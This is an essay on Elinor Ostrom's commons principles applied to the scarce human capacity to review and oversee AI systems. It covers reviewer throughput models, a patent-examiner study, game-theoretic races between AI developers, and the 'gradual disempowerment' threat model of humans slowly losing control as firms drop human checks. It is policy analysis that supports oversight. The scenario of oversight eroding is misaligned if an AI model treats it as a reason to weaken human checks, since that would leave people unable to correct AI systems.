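# Ostrom's design principles and the shared human capacity to oversee AI

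## Ostrom's eight principles and what shared human oversight is

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was a political scientist at Indiana University who studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In 1990 she published eight "design principles", conditions she had found in communities whose shared resources had stayed productive for generations. This work earned her the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Other researchers have since applied the principles to knowledge, software and, recently, artificial intelligence. AI strains one shared resource in particular, the time of people competent to check what AI systems produce and do. Many organisations draw on the same people, and each can save money by checking less. Whether Ostrom's principles could sustain this shared resource depends on what the principles are, why they worked where they did, and what exactly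 the organisations share.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

For two decades before Ostrom's book, discussion of shared resources usually started from "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article that the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the gain, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everyone who uses the pasture. So even herders who are neither stupid nor unusually greedy have reason to keep adding animals, and when they all do, the grass gives out.

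In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) presented the argument as a game between two herders who share a meadow that can feed L animals for a season. A herder cooperates by grazing L/2 animals and defects by grazing as many as he can sell at a profit. If both cooperate, each earns 10 units. If both defect, neither earns anything. If only one defects, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by defecting whatever the other does (11 against 10 if the other cooperates, 0 against −1 if he defects), so both defect and earn nothing, though each would have preferred the 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by an act that leaves everyone worse off when all do it.

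Hardin and many who followed him saw two solutions: state control and private ownership. Ostrom worked through state control with the same numbers. If an agency fines every defector 2 units, a lone defector earns 9 instead of 11, and cooperation becomes the better choice. This assumes the agency knows exactly what the meadow can bear, sees every herder, fines only the guilty and costs nothing to run. If it makes mistakes, cooperation is the better choice only when the chance of being fined for defecting exceeds the chance of being wrongly fined for cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. An agency that catches 70 per cent of defectors and wrongly fines 30 per cent of cooperators leaves the herders in the same dilemma and makes them poorer by the amount of the fines.

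Ostrom's deeper objection was that the models treat people's situation as fixed. The prisoners in the dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but herders who live side by side for life can talk, agree on limits, watch each other and hire a guard. She therefore insisted on distinguishing open access from a governed commons, a difference that Hardin's parable obscures. Under open access, nobody limits who may take from the resource, and Hardin's logic often holds. In a governed commons, a defined group has access under rules about how much each member may take, when, and how. What a member gains by restraint or cheating then depends on those rules and how well the group enforces them. Ostrom did not claim that groups always manage this, and her book includes fisheries and irrigation projects where they failed.

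### Taking from a resource and keeping it up

Ostrom defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people out of it is costly, though not impossible, and whose yield shrinks for everyone else when one person takes some. Economists call the second property subtractability. Irrigation water has it because water on one farmer's field cannot also go onto his neighbour's, while a weather forecast lacks it because both farmers can use the same one. Ostrom's examples of common-pool resources include fishing grounds, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers.

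She also distinguished the system, such as a fishery or a canal, from the units it yields, such as tons of fish or cubic metres of water. The system is a stock and the units are a flow. A renewable resource lasts as long as users, on average, withdraw no more than the system replaces.

This leaves two kinds of work, appropriation and provision. Appropriation is taking units from the system, and the problem is to divide a limited flow without waste or fighting. Provision is building and maintaining the system, and the temptation is to let others clear the canal and then use the water. Failure at one tends to cause failure at the other. Farmers who think the water is divided unfairly stop clearing the canal, and a silted canal leaves less water to divide.

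### The eight principles, with Törbel as the example

Ostrom looked for cases in which people had solved both problems for a long time without an outside authority running things for them. The institutions she examined in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines ranged in age from about a century to more than a thousand years. The particular rules differed from place to place. What recurred was more general, and in plain words it comes to this:

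1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules that fit: limits on taking suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the people who watch over the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
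5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of a breach.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested institutions: where the resource is part of a larger system, rule-making bodies sit in layers, each handling problems of its own scale.

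Törbel, a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais, shows most of these at work. The anthropologist Robert Netting wrote a book about his fieldwork there. In a comparative study of Swiss commons, Tobias Haller and his co-authors observe that it had a major effect on the debate around Ostrom's own book. Households in Törbel own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately. They hold the high summer pasture (the alp), the forests, the waste land, the irrigation system and the paths in common. The villagers had known both kinds of ownership for at least five centuries, so Netting did not regard the common land as a leftover from more primitive times. They kept common tenure for land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably and is useful only in large tracts.

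In 1483 the villagers of Törbel signed articles under which buying land there did not give an outsider a right to the alp. Existing members kept the power to admit newcomers. Ostrom puts boundaries first on her list because people will not invest in a resource if strangers may reap the result. Users who expect strangers to strip the resource also have reason to strip it first. Boundaries are not enough, since a closed group can still ruin a pasture.

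The villagers' best-known rule, from 1517, barred citizens from sending more cows to the alp in summer than they could feed through the winter. Winter feed came largely from a household's own hay meadows, so the rule tied each family's share of the common grass to something that neighbours could see and the family could not easily inflate. It also prevented people from buying cattle in spring, fattening them on the alp and selling them in autumn. Owners who sent more cattle usually owed more labour on roads, paths and avalanche-damaged huts. These are examples of what Ostrom meant by rules that fit local conditions. A rule framed for irrigation water would be useless on an alp, and she found that even neighbouring irrigation districts in Spain needed different rules. The wintering rule did not guarantee that the alp could support all the cattle that the households could feed through the winter.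 Ostrom reported that overuse of Swiss alps was rare, but occurred where the limits were too loose or where several villages shared one alp without a common set of rules.

All citizens of Törbel voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to settle policy and elect officials. People who handle the resource daily are the first to notice when a rule stops working, and if they can change it easily, they can adapt the rules as conditions change. Tufts University's *Design principles for commons*, a teaching summary of Ostrom's work, adds that people are more willing to support rules they helped to make.

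Keeping a rule in a dry year, however, is harder than agreeing to it. To explain why people do keep rules, Ostrom draws on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied why people pay taxes. Most comply willingly as long as they believe that most others do, and they stop when they begin to feel like suckers. Monitoring sustains that belief, and occasional punishment reinforces it. It had long been a puzzle why anyone would take the trouble to watch the neighbours for everybody's benefit. Ostrom's answer was that good rules make watching easy or reward it. In Törbel the cows went up to the herdsmen together, and somebody had to count them immediately, because the count determined each family's share of the summer's cheese. The official who enforced the wintering rule kept half of every fine. A user who watches also learns how many others are complying, which he needs to know to decide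 whether to keep complying himself.

Törbel is a less tidy example for sanctions, since its fines for exceeding the quota were substantial from the start. The Japanese mountain villages in Ostrom's book fit better. A patrolling guard there would settle an occasional breach for some cash or sake, while a stubborn offender could eventually be ostracized or banished. Ostrom reasoned that someone who normally keeps the rules and slips in a bad year needs a reminder, and that a crushing fine would only make him resentful. Tufts University notes that a community may also hesitate to use a harsh penalty, in which case the penalty won't deter anyone.

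The remaining principles concern disputes and relations beyond the group. People can honestly disagree about how a rule applies, and a long dispute gives both sides an excuse to stop complying. For centuries, irrigators in Valencia have taken their disputes to a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, where the heads of the canal communities decide on the spot and without lawyers. In such a court, a clear, inexpensive decision matters more than perfect consistency between judgments. Recognition by higher authorities matters because local rules lose their force once a user who dislikes them can get those authorities to set them aside. Nesting, or organising groups within larger ones, addresses problems too large for one group, such as managing an alp shared by several villages. The Swiss user organisations sit within village, canton and federation, each of which accepts them as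 legitimate. Nesting is one application of what Ostrom and her husband Vincent called polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority act partly independently of one another.

Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that the principles were necessary for success, let alone sufficient. They were regularities she had found in institutions that lasted, together with an account of why they might have helped. A village that copied all eight might still fail for reasons the list leaves out. At Törbel, late marriage, widespread celibacy and emigration held down the population until the nineteenth century, so for most of its history the wintering rule never had to cope with a surge in demand. Anderies and Janssen (2012), in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*, judged that the principles had stood the test of time, but they were paying tribute to a colleague shortly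 after her death, and the main evidence has to come from field studies.

### Human oversight as something to share

Human oversight of AI means people checking what AI systems do, with the time, knowledge and authority to correct or stop them. An employee who approves two hundred AI-written reports a day may have the knowledge and authority but lacks the time, so his approval is only a formal sign-off. Substantive review is thorough enough to find the errors it is meant to catch. Oversight capacity is the amount of competent oversight available in a given period, and it depends on the number of people, their time and skill, and their access to the systems.

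Ostrom's terms fit shared human oversight fairly easily. Reviewers' hours are the resource units, and an organisation appropriates some of them when it sends work to a reviewer. Training new reviewers and keeping existing ones in practice is provision. The nearest existing application of her principles is *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which restates all eight for five layers of AI resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Human overseers are not a separate layer. Drawing on later work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, Garrido-Merchán does note that copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but the labour of curating it, documenting it and vouching for its origin is scarce, and labour used in one place cannot be used in another. The same applies to overseers, because oversight consists almost entirely of such labour.

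The capacity comes in four forms, which differ in who can use it and who has reason to maintain it. One form is the time of reviewers who serve many adopters at once. An adopter is any organisation or person that uses AI systems to do work, while a developer builds them. These reviewers include volunteers who maintain open-source software and scientists who referee papers for journals. Almost anyone can send them something, and the hour they spend on one submission is unavailable for the others, so this form most resembles the pasture shared by Hardin's herders.

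By contrast, an adopter's own overseers are on its payroll, so a rival cannot use their time without hiring them away.

Employers recruit from the same supply of programmers, doctors, lawyers and engineers who know their field well enough to catch a machine's mistakes in it. A firm that trains a beginner bears the cost and may lose her to a competitor, so each firm would rather the others did the training. The last form is outside evaluators and regulators, which include the testing organisations, auditors and public agencies that examine developers and adopters. They have small staffs and often only as much access as the examined company allows. Whether all four forms are common-pool resources in the strict sense is a question for formal analysis.

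### Why competition may wear oversight down

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that the shared human capacity to oversee AI will shrink if nobody defends it. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without the deliberate misuse or sudden seizure of control by a hostile system that most writing on catastrophic AI risk focuses on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human work. As AI systems take over that work, the institutions stop depending on people, which also weakens the influence people have through voting and buying.

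They argue in their economic chapter that as AI systems come to make faster and better decisions, firms that keep strict human checks will probably fall behind firms that hand over control, and may go out of business. Firms can add AI labour for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, so the work may become too fast, too large and too complex for people to check. Even before a task is automated, firms and students who expect machines to take it over stop investing in human skill at it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the handover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

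In Ostrom's terms, the flood of AI output is a problem of appropriation and the disinvestment is a failure of provision. The race between firms resembles the herders' game, with two differences. First, a herder defects by taking too much, while an adopter that cuts its own checking defects by failing to provide, and harms others only if its unchecked work reaches a shared reviewer, a customer or the public. Second, Hardin's cooperative herder loses a unit of profit but can cooperate again next season, while the careful firm in *Gradual Disempowerment* may not survive to do so. That makes restraint harder to sustain than it was in a village where a more efficient neighbour could not force anyone off the alp.

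The argument is a hedged forecast from incentives. It assumes that AI systems are good enough that human checking costs more than it saves, and that a firm that skips the checking does not itself pay for most of the errors. Where customers leave, insurers raise their prices or courts award damages, a careful firm may do better than a careless one, and then there is no dilemma. Firms in some industries probably bear much more of the cost of their unchecked mistakes than firms in others. The argument also does not show that firms cannot bind themselves. Most theorists before Ostrom would have predicted on similar grounds that Törbel's alp would be ruined, and it was not.

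It is more useful to ask which of the eight principles people can meet, for which of the four forms of capacity, and at what scale, than to ask whether AI oversight is "a commons". The scale could be a single software project, a profession, a country, or the world market. Each combination can be checked against evidence. For a given body of reviewers, one can ask whether its users have drawn a boundary around it, whether they can see each other's conduct well enough to enforce a limit, and whether substantive review held up as the volume of AI-generated work rose. Volunteers on one project may be able to meet a principle that rival companies on three continents cannot, because the companies can hide how little they check. If groups that meet the principles lose their reviewers as fast as groups that do not, that counts against the whole idea.

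## Formal models of oversight as a shared resource

### Which of the four forms are common-pool resources

Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource sets two tests, subtractability and costly exclusion.

Reviewers who serve many adopters meet both conditions. Their time is subtractable, since an hour spent on one submission is unavailable for others, and a project or journal that invites work from strangers cannot exclude them without giving up part of its purpose. It can, however, restrict them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, reports that the preprint server arXiv now limits each submitter to two submissions a month. Such a limit works only if the server can tell submitters apart, and it delays honest work along with the rest.

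Outside evaluators' time is also subtractable. A week that a testing organisation spends on one developer's system is lost to every other developer, though anyone can read the published findings without using them up. Some evaluators can exclude users more easily than others. A private evaluator can turn a client away, so its time is like any other professional service. A public regulator usually has to deal with whatever falls under its mandate, and a developer that releases twice as many systems takes up more of its staff's time. Unlike the herders on Törbel's alp, who all wanted the grass, a company under examination may be content for the examiners to be busy elsewhere.

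The supply of skilled people only partly fits the model of a shared resource. A firm that hires an engineer takes her away from its rivals, but wages determine who gets her, so no quota is needed. The difficulty is in training enough people, and how serious it is depends on who pays for the training. If beginners accept low wages while they learn, the firm may have recovered its training costs by the time they leave. Unlike a fish stock, skill is maintained by moderate use, so it can decline from too little reviewing as well as from too much.

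The overseers a firm employs to check its own AI are not a common-pool resource, because employment contracts easily keep rivals from using them. Departments within the firm may still compete for the same few experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can handle, and argues that organisations need to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. But a firm does not need the institutions a village uses to govern a shared resource, because its head can hire more experts or decide whose work comes first.

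### When rivals dismiss their own checkers

A real objection to treating AI oversight as a commons is that one company's cuts to oversight need not deplete another's. If a bank dismisses half the people who check its AI-written credit decisions, another bank keeps all its checkers and, if anything, has more people to hire. The first bank's lower costs push the second to make the same cuts. A quota on the use of reviewers would not address this competition, because nobody is overusing them. Naito makes a similar distinction when he excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument, since the hospital controls its own caseload and extra staff and better tools may keep pace with it.

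Even if the objection is right and there is no shared pool, there can still be a social dilemma. When a farmer vaccinates his cattle, his neighbours also benefit because the disease spreads less. He pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so he may vaccinate too little. Likewise, a firm may check its AI output too little when errors also affect people outside the firm.

For private overseers, the useful principles on Ostrom's list are those that help people keep agreements: rules that the parties make themselves, monitoring, sanctions, and a way to settle disputes. Clear boundaries still matter, but they mark who is party to the agreement, since there is no physical resource to fence off. Monitoring is harder than on a shared alpine pasture, where anyone could count the cows, because nobody outside a bank can count the minutes its staff spend on a file.

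### The throughput condition

A model of shared reviewers starts with the condition that they have enough time for the work, which Naito writes as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need accountable review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Two hundred items a week at one hour each need 200 hours. If reviewers have only 100 hours, they must leave half the items unreviewed, give each item half the time it needs, or do some of both.

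The damage is hard for an institution to see because it learns only of the errors its reviewers find. If a fraction p of V outputs contain errors and reviewers detect a fraction d of those, they find Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). As V rises and d falls, the number of errors found can stay level while the number missed grows.

Better AI systems may not solve this problem, even if they make each item quicker to check. Naito divides L into triage (deciding whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so what standard applies), judgment, and response, which is the work that follows a decision, such as drafting a reasoned refusal. Accuracy mainly reduces judgment. Response grows with the number of outputs that reviewers accept, so a system that produces more acceptable work also creates more work for people.

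Naito then proves that if load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, load overtakes capacity in finite time, however large capacity's initial lead. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling capacity postpones the crossing by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years, whereas halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that any given field meets its premises. Naito himself calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and nobody has measured whether L is growing. The weakest premise is probably that capacity cannot compound too. If AI tools sped up reviewers at the same rate as submitters, load would never catch up. Naito replies that where a person is accountable, somebody must check the AI checker. That is a good answer where a court will hold the reviewer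 responsible, but a weaker one where a tool catches most errors before the reviewer looks.

Naito also cites evidence on how reviewers respond to having less time per item. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the United States patent office, where each promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for an application by ten to fifteen per cent. For artificial-intelligence patents, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. They followed nearly 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner across pay grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not receive better ones.

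As time per application fell by about half, the same examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. The average grant rate over all applications was 68 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman also found that examiners searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, the kind of rejection that takes longest to prepare. The extra patents seem to have been weak, since inventors whose American patents were granted after these promotions succeeded less often at the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

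The finding is strong for patent offices and suggestive elsewhere. American law obliges an examiner to grant a patent unless she can give a reason not to, so haste pushes her errors towards approval, whereas a hurried journal editor can reject a paper without that constraint. The two highest promotions also give examiners more power to sign off their own decisions, which could itself raise grant rates, but rates rose at the lower promotions too, where that power didn't change. The shortage of time came from a staffing rule, not from a flood of applications, so whether overload has the same effect is a question for studies of reviewers facing AI-generated work.

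### Ten firms and two hundred items

A hypothetical example shows why submitters would knowingly overload reviewers they depend on, which the throughput condition does not explain. Ten firms share reviewers who can fully check 200 items a week. If the firms send more, the reviewers spread their time evenly, and review quality q falls to 200 divided by the total. A firm earns 3q − 1 per item, where 3 is the value of a fully checked item and 1 is the cost of producing it. If each firm sends 20 items, q is 1 and each firm earns 40.

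If one firm sends 40 items, the total rises to 220 and q falls to 0.909, so each item earns 1.727. That firm earns 69.1 and the other nine earn 34.5 each. The reviewers have no more time, so the extra 20 items add 20 to costs and nothing to the combined value. The firm gains 29.1 by drawing reviewers' attention away from the other firms' work, and those firms together lose 49.1.

A firm earns more by sending 40 than by sending 20, whatever the other nine firms do. If k of the others send 40, the firm earns 20(20 − k)/(10 + k) by sending 20 and 40(19 − k)/(11 + k) by sending 40.

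| Other firms sending 40 | Earnings from sending 20 | Earnings from sending 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 69.1 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 45.7 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 30.6 | 13.1 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 8.4 |

The gain is positive for every k from 0 to 9, because it has the same sign as 160 + 9k − k², which is at least 160 in that range. So all ten firms send 40 and each earns 20, half of what each would have earned with restraint. If firms can instead choose any number, each settles at 54, where none can gain by changing its own number. Review quality is then 0.37 and each firm earns 6.

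To deter the first breach, the penalty times the chance of detection must be at least 29.1. If the group detects half of all breaches, the penalty must be about 58. If it detects a tenth, the penalty must be about 291, which is more than seven weeks' earnings for a firm that keeps the rule. Wrongful fines raise the required penalty, as they did for Ostrom's herders. If the group detects half of breaches but wrongly fines one compliant firm in ten, the penalty must rise from 58 to about 73. This is a reason to take Ostrom's fourth and fifth principles together, since mild first penalties are enough only where users see most of what their neighbours do.

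Firms that deal with each other every week might manage without fines. Suppose everyone sees a breach immediately and sends 40 from then on. The offender gains 29.1 once and afterwards earns 20 a week instead of 40. A breach therefore leaves a firm worse off if it values each week's earnings at more than about 59 per cent of the previous week's. It may still benefit a firm that expects to fail unless it grows now, like the careful firm in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

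This result depends partly on the formula's assumption that quality falls in proportion to the time per item. If q were instead √(200/total), half the time would still give 71 per cent of the quality. Ten firms that all sent 40 would then earn 44.9 each, more than the 40 they earn by restraint, and there would be no tragedy to prevent. We can't tell from the patent study which curve is more accurate, because a higher grant rate is not a count of errors missed. The formula also assumes that firms profit from thorough review. A firm that needs only the reviewer's signature earns as much from a cursory review as from a thorough one. In that case, whoever relies on the item bears the loss, and the firms have no common interest in a quota.

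### A fixed quota when demand keeps doubling

A quota of 20 items per firm works while the firms have about 200 items a week to send. Suppose demand doubles every four months, far faster than the growth of 10 to 27 per cent a year that Naito assumes for most of his calculations. The firms then have 1,600 items a week after one year and 12,800 after two. The quota still admits 200, so the share reviewed falls to one in eight and then to one in 64. Reviewers check the admitted items as thoroughly as before, but the rest wait or the firms use them unchecked.

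Keeping the quota also becomes harder. After a year each firm has 160 items. If items held back earn nothing, a firm that sends 150 while the others keep to 20 earns 122.7 instead of 40, so at a detection rate of one in ten the penalty needed to deter it rises from 291 to about 827. Doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by four months. Naito proves that when demand compounds and review capacity is fixed, an institution can keep its queue bounded only by admitting a share of demand that falls towards zero.

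His own design accepts this and tries to make the rationing orderly. The reviewing institution caps its reviewers' hours. It scores each submission by things anyone can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references. Someone who exceeds the ordinary score or allowance pays with a verified person's waiting time, because a money fee high enough to restrain a rich applicant would exclude many poorer ones. (Naito offers the waiting as proof that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it as it stands.)

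Counting claims to protect examiners resembles Törbel's practice of counting cows before the summer, but a Törbel family could not easily inflate its winter hay. An applicant with a language model can reshape a document to suit whatever the office counts, and Naito expects the score to lose its effect as applicants learn. In his simulation, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but it lost this advantage in most runs if the score stopped working within about six years. The three-year figure is illustrative because he assumed the parameter ranges rather than estimating them. By year 20, more than 90 per cent of demand exceeded capacity in the median run under every strategy he tried.

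### From one person's habit to a prisoner's dilemma

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts with a single person deciding whether to check an AI system's answer, and distinguishes five strategies. The most demanding is reflective augmentation, in which the user looks for objections to the output and accepts a conclusion only once she can reconstruct the reasons herself. In collaborative synthesis, the user and the system take turns revising a draft. In supervisory verification, the user audits facts and sources before using the output. In selective offloading, she checks closely only when the stakes are high. In instrumental delegation, she accepts the output unless it contains a glaring error.

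People switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, what errors they notice and how tiresome checking has become. These influences can reinforce each other. A user who trusts the system and wants to produce a lot checks little, so she finds few errors and has no reason to check more. Hila calls this throughput lock-in. Users who start with less trust tend to end up checking the outputs that matter most.

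Hila turns individual habits into a collective problem by reducing them to a choice between responsible use, which includes verification where needed, and delegative use, which maximises volume. Each user receives R if both are responsible and P if both delegate. If only one delegates, that user receives T and the responsible user receives S. With T > R > P > S, this is the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs follow the same order as the 11, 10, 0 and −1 in Ostrom's example of two herders.

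Hila assumes this order of payoffs without measuring it, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The case for it is that careful use gives society reliable knowledge and trustworthy products, but each person contributes so little that people leave the care to others. The economist Mancur Olson made that argument about large groups in general. The argument does not fit every pair of users, since a student who checks her sources loses nothing when a classmate doesn't, unless the teacher rewards length. When users share a reviewer, however, one user's choices affect what the others get. In the ten-firm example, a firm earns 69.1 if it alone over-sends, 40 if every firm restrains itself, 20 if every firm over-sends, and 11.6 if it alone restrains itself, which matches Hila's order.

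Hila instead models disclosure in small groups as a coordination game. Members choose between a high standard, under which they disclose AI use and trace where the facts came from, and a low one. Each does best by matching the others, and all prefer the high standard. A group that has reached the high standard can stay there without penalties, because nobody gains by switching to the low one alone. It is harder for a group to move from the low standard to the high one together. Rival firms that mistook a coordination problem for a prisoner's dilemma would spend money on inspectors when a published standard might have been enough.

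Hila argues that communication matters in both games, because someone who sees only that her colleagues produce more will conclude that she must delegate too. Private claims such as "I don't use AI" are easy to make and prove little. Open discussion of what use is acceptable can do better because, Hila argues, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people who give each other reasons for a norm incur an obligation to keep it. Institutions can then change the payoffs through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Without discussion or institutions, Hila expects careful users to drift into delegation once most others have done so, even as errors spread and people become worse at judging the output.

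That is close to Ostrom's view, and Hila cites her against Olson for showing that repeated contact and communication reward people who reciprocate. The formal part of the paper supports it only loosely. Its equations include factors that affect behaviour but don't give them values, so they show how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is. Experiments can better answer whether talk restrains competitors.

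### Races, sanctions and promises

A model of the contest between rival developers has to include change over time. Evolutionary game theory does this by replacing the calculating player with a population whose members copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends a race model that first appeared in *To regulate or not* (2019). In the model, two developers compete over a series of rounds for a large prize. A SAFE developer pays for precautions each round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but if it wins, a disaster destroys everything it has gained with probability p.

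When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, two inequalities determine the outcome. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means that speed does not make up for the risk. Copying leads the population to safety only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1, a stricter condition because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are disaster risks of about 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers race and are better off doing so. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety unprompted. They face a social dilemma only between the two thresholds, where they would all gain from safety but race anyway.

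Han and colleagues first let developers punish every unsafe rival by slowing it down. Between the thresholds, this helps when the punishment hurts the offender much more than the punisher. When it hurts both equally, unsafe conduct stays common over much of the range. When the risk is below 33 per cent, the effective version does harm because it suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers jointly. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. To avoid it, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance, which is often impossible with a new technology.

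In their alternative, each developer may promise before the race to act safely, and the agreement stands only if both promise. A developer that breaks the agreement faces a sanction from its partner or an outside institution, while one that never promised faces none. The agreement depends on players who promise, keep their word, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses to promise, so that refusers gain no lead over them. In simulated populations of 100 with this option, players who openly took risks prevailed when the risk was low. Players who promised and punished prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma range, and above that most players acted safely without promising. Where punishment was inefficient, players who promised and then cheated could persist.

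The result favours self-governance, since a rule that binds only those who accept it did better than a rule imposed on all. But it depends on a partner who sees the breach and can respond in the next round, and a developer's skipped safety check is not visible in this way. *To regulate or not* did include a chance at each step that others discover an unsafe player, which plays the same role as the detection rate in the ten-firm example.

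A second weakness is that, in these payoffs, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's own gains but harms nobody else. If outsiders also lost a sum equal to the prize, safety would become the better collective choice at a risk of about 17 per cent instead of 33, with s still at 1.5. Some of what counts as over-regulation in the model would then be ordinary protection of third parties.

Later models include the users of AI systems. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists monitor developers where formal regulation is lacking and inform users, who may refuse a product they believe unsafe. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and adjust how much they trust it. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive over time, while weak enforcement allows unsafe strategies to persist or even dominate. Both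 papers give some of the monitoring to people with a stake in the product, which is closer to Ostrom's fourth principle than a race between two developers alone. But checking takes effort, and a user who trusts a product because others have tested it free-rides on theirs.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists what models of mixed human and AI populations tend to leave out. People and AI systems vary far more than the models allow, laws change while behaviour adapts to them, and AI agents that belong to one company may act in concert. The largest gap for Ostrom's question is that the models keep the rules fixed. Developers in the commitment model choose among five strategies set by the modellers. They cannot hold a meeting, propose a different rule or hire a monitor, and Ostrom criticised the herders' game for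 ruling out such steps.

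## Field studies of local commons

### Lasting, fragile and failed commons

Real herders and fishers can hold the meetings that the models leave out, but meeting does not guarantee success. Ostrom compared the long-lasting communities she studied with others that had struggled. Of her fourteen entries, some of which cover several neighbouring sites, she rated six as robust, three as fragile and five as failures. She used "fragile" for cases where the users had solved some of their immediate problems, but where she would hesitate to predict that their institutions would last.

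The six robust entries meet every principle that applies to them, and none of the failures meets more than three. The groundwater basins of southern California are probably the most informative cases, because they can be compared over time as well as with other places. Pumpers in the Raymond, West and Central basins near Los Angeles were once racing to extract water while seawater threatened to seep in. They had courts to settle disputes and a legal right to organise, but met none of the other six principles. They formed voluntary associations, gathered accurate information about the water and negotiated limits on pumping. The resulting institutions met all eight principles and had lasted 30 to 40 years when Ostrom wrote.

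Pumpers in the Mojave Desert, under the same state laws, tried to settle water rights for fifteen basins and an underground river at once. They never agreed on whether the whole region was short of water, or on whether large and small pumpers should have equal standing. The litigation stopped in 1974 and the overpumping continued, so courts and the right to organise were evidently not enough to end it.

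### A Sri Lankan fishery, principle by principle

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, had good rules but still ruined the profits of its fishery. Ostrom took the case from Paul Alexander, who spent two years there around 1971. The villagers caught anchovies with beach seines, half-mile-long nets that took at least eight men to haul ashore. The beach had room for two nets at a time, and the first haul of the morning was usually the largest and fetched the best price. The nets therefore took turns in a fixed sequence, which eventually gave each one a dawn haul on each side of the beach. Alexander never saw a dispute about the order of turns, although there were three murders and seventeen serious assaults during his stay.

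The sequence shared the chances fairly but did not limit the number of nets. Twenty to thirty nets would have made the best use of the beach. The village had 32 registered nets in 1933, 71 in operation by 1945 and 108 on the official list by 1966. In 1971 the average net was used only seven times, although a new one cost about three times a household's annual income.

| Principle | In a lasting commons | At Mawelle after 1938 |
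|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Törbel's villagers decided which newcomers could use the alp | Outsiders could buy shares in nets, and officials registered new nets |
| Rules that fit | Spanish irrigators matched their turns to the local water supply | Present: the sequence suited the beach and the fish |
| Collective choice | Törbel's cattle owners met every year | Absent: a law of 1933 fixed the rules, and villagers lost the right to change them |
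| Monitoring | The next irrigator waits beside the canal for his turn | Present: each owner knew which nets came before and after his |
| Graduated sanctions | Japanese guards settled small breaches for cash or sake | Ostrom's table marks them as present, but her text does not count them |
| Conflict resolution | Valencia's irrigators had a weekly court | Absent: the quarrel over new nets ended in a brawl at sea |
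| Right to organise | Spanish irrigators ran their own canals | Absent: police enforced the entry of nets the villagers had tried to exclude |
| Nested institutions | Philippine irrigators worked in teams of five to ten, within associations that formed a federation | Absent |

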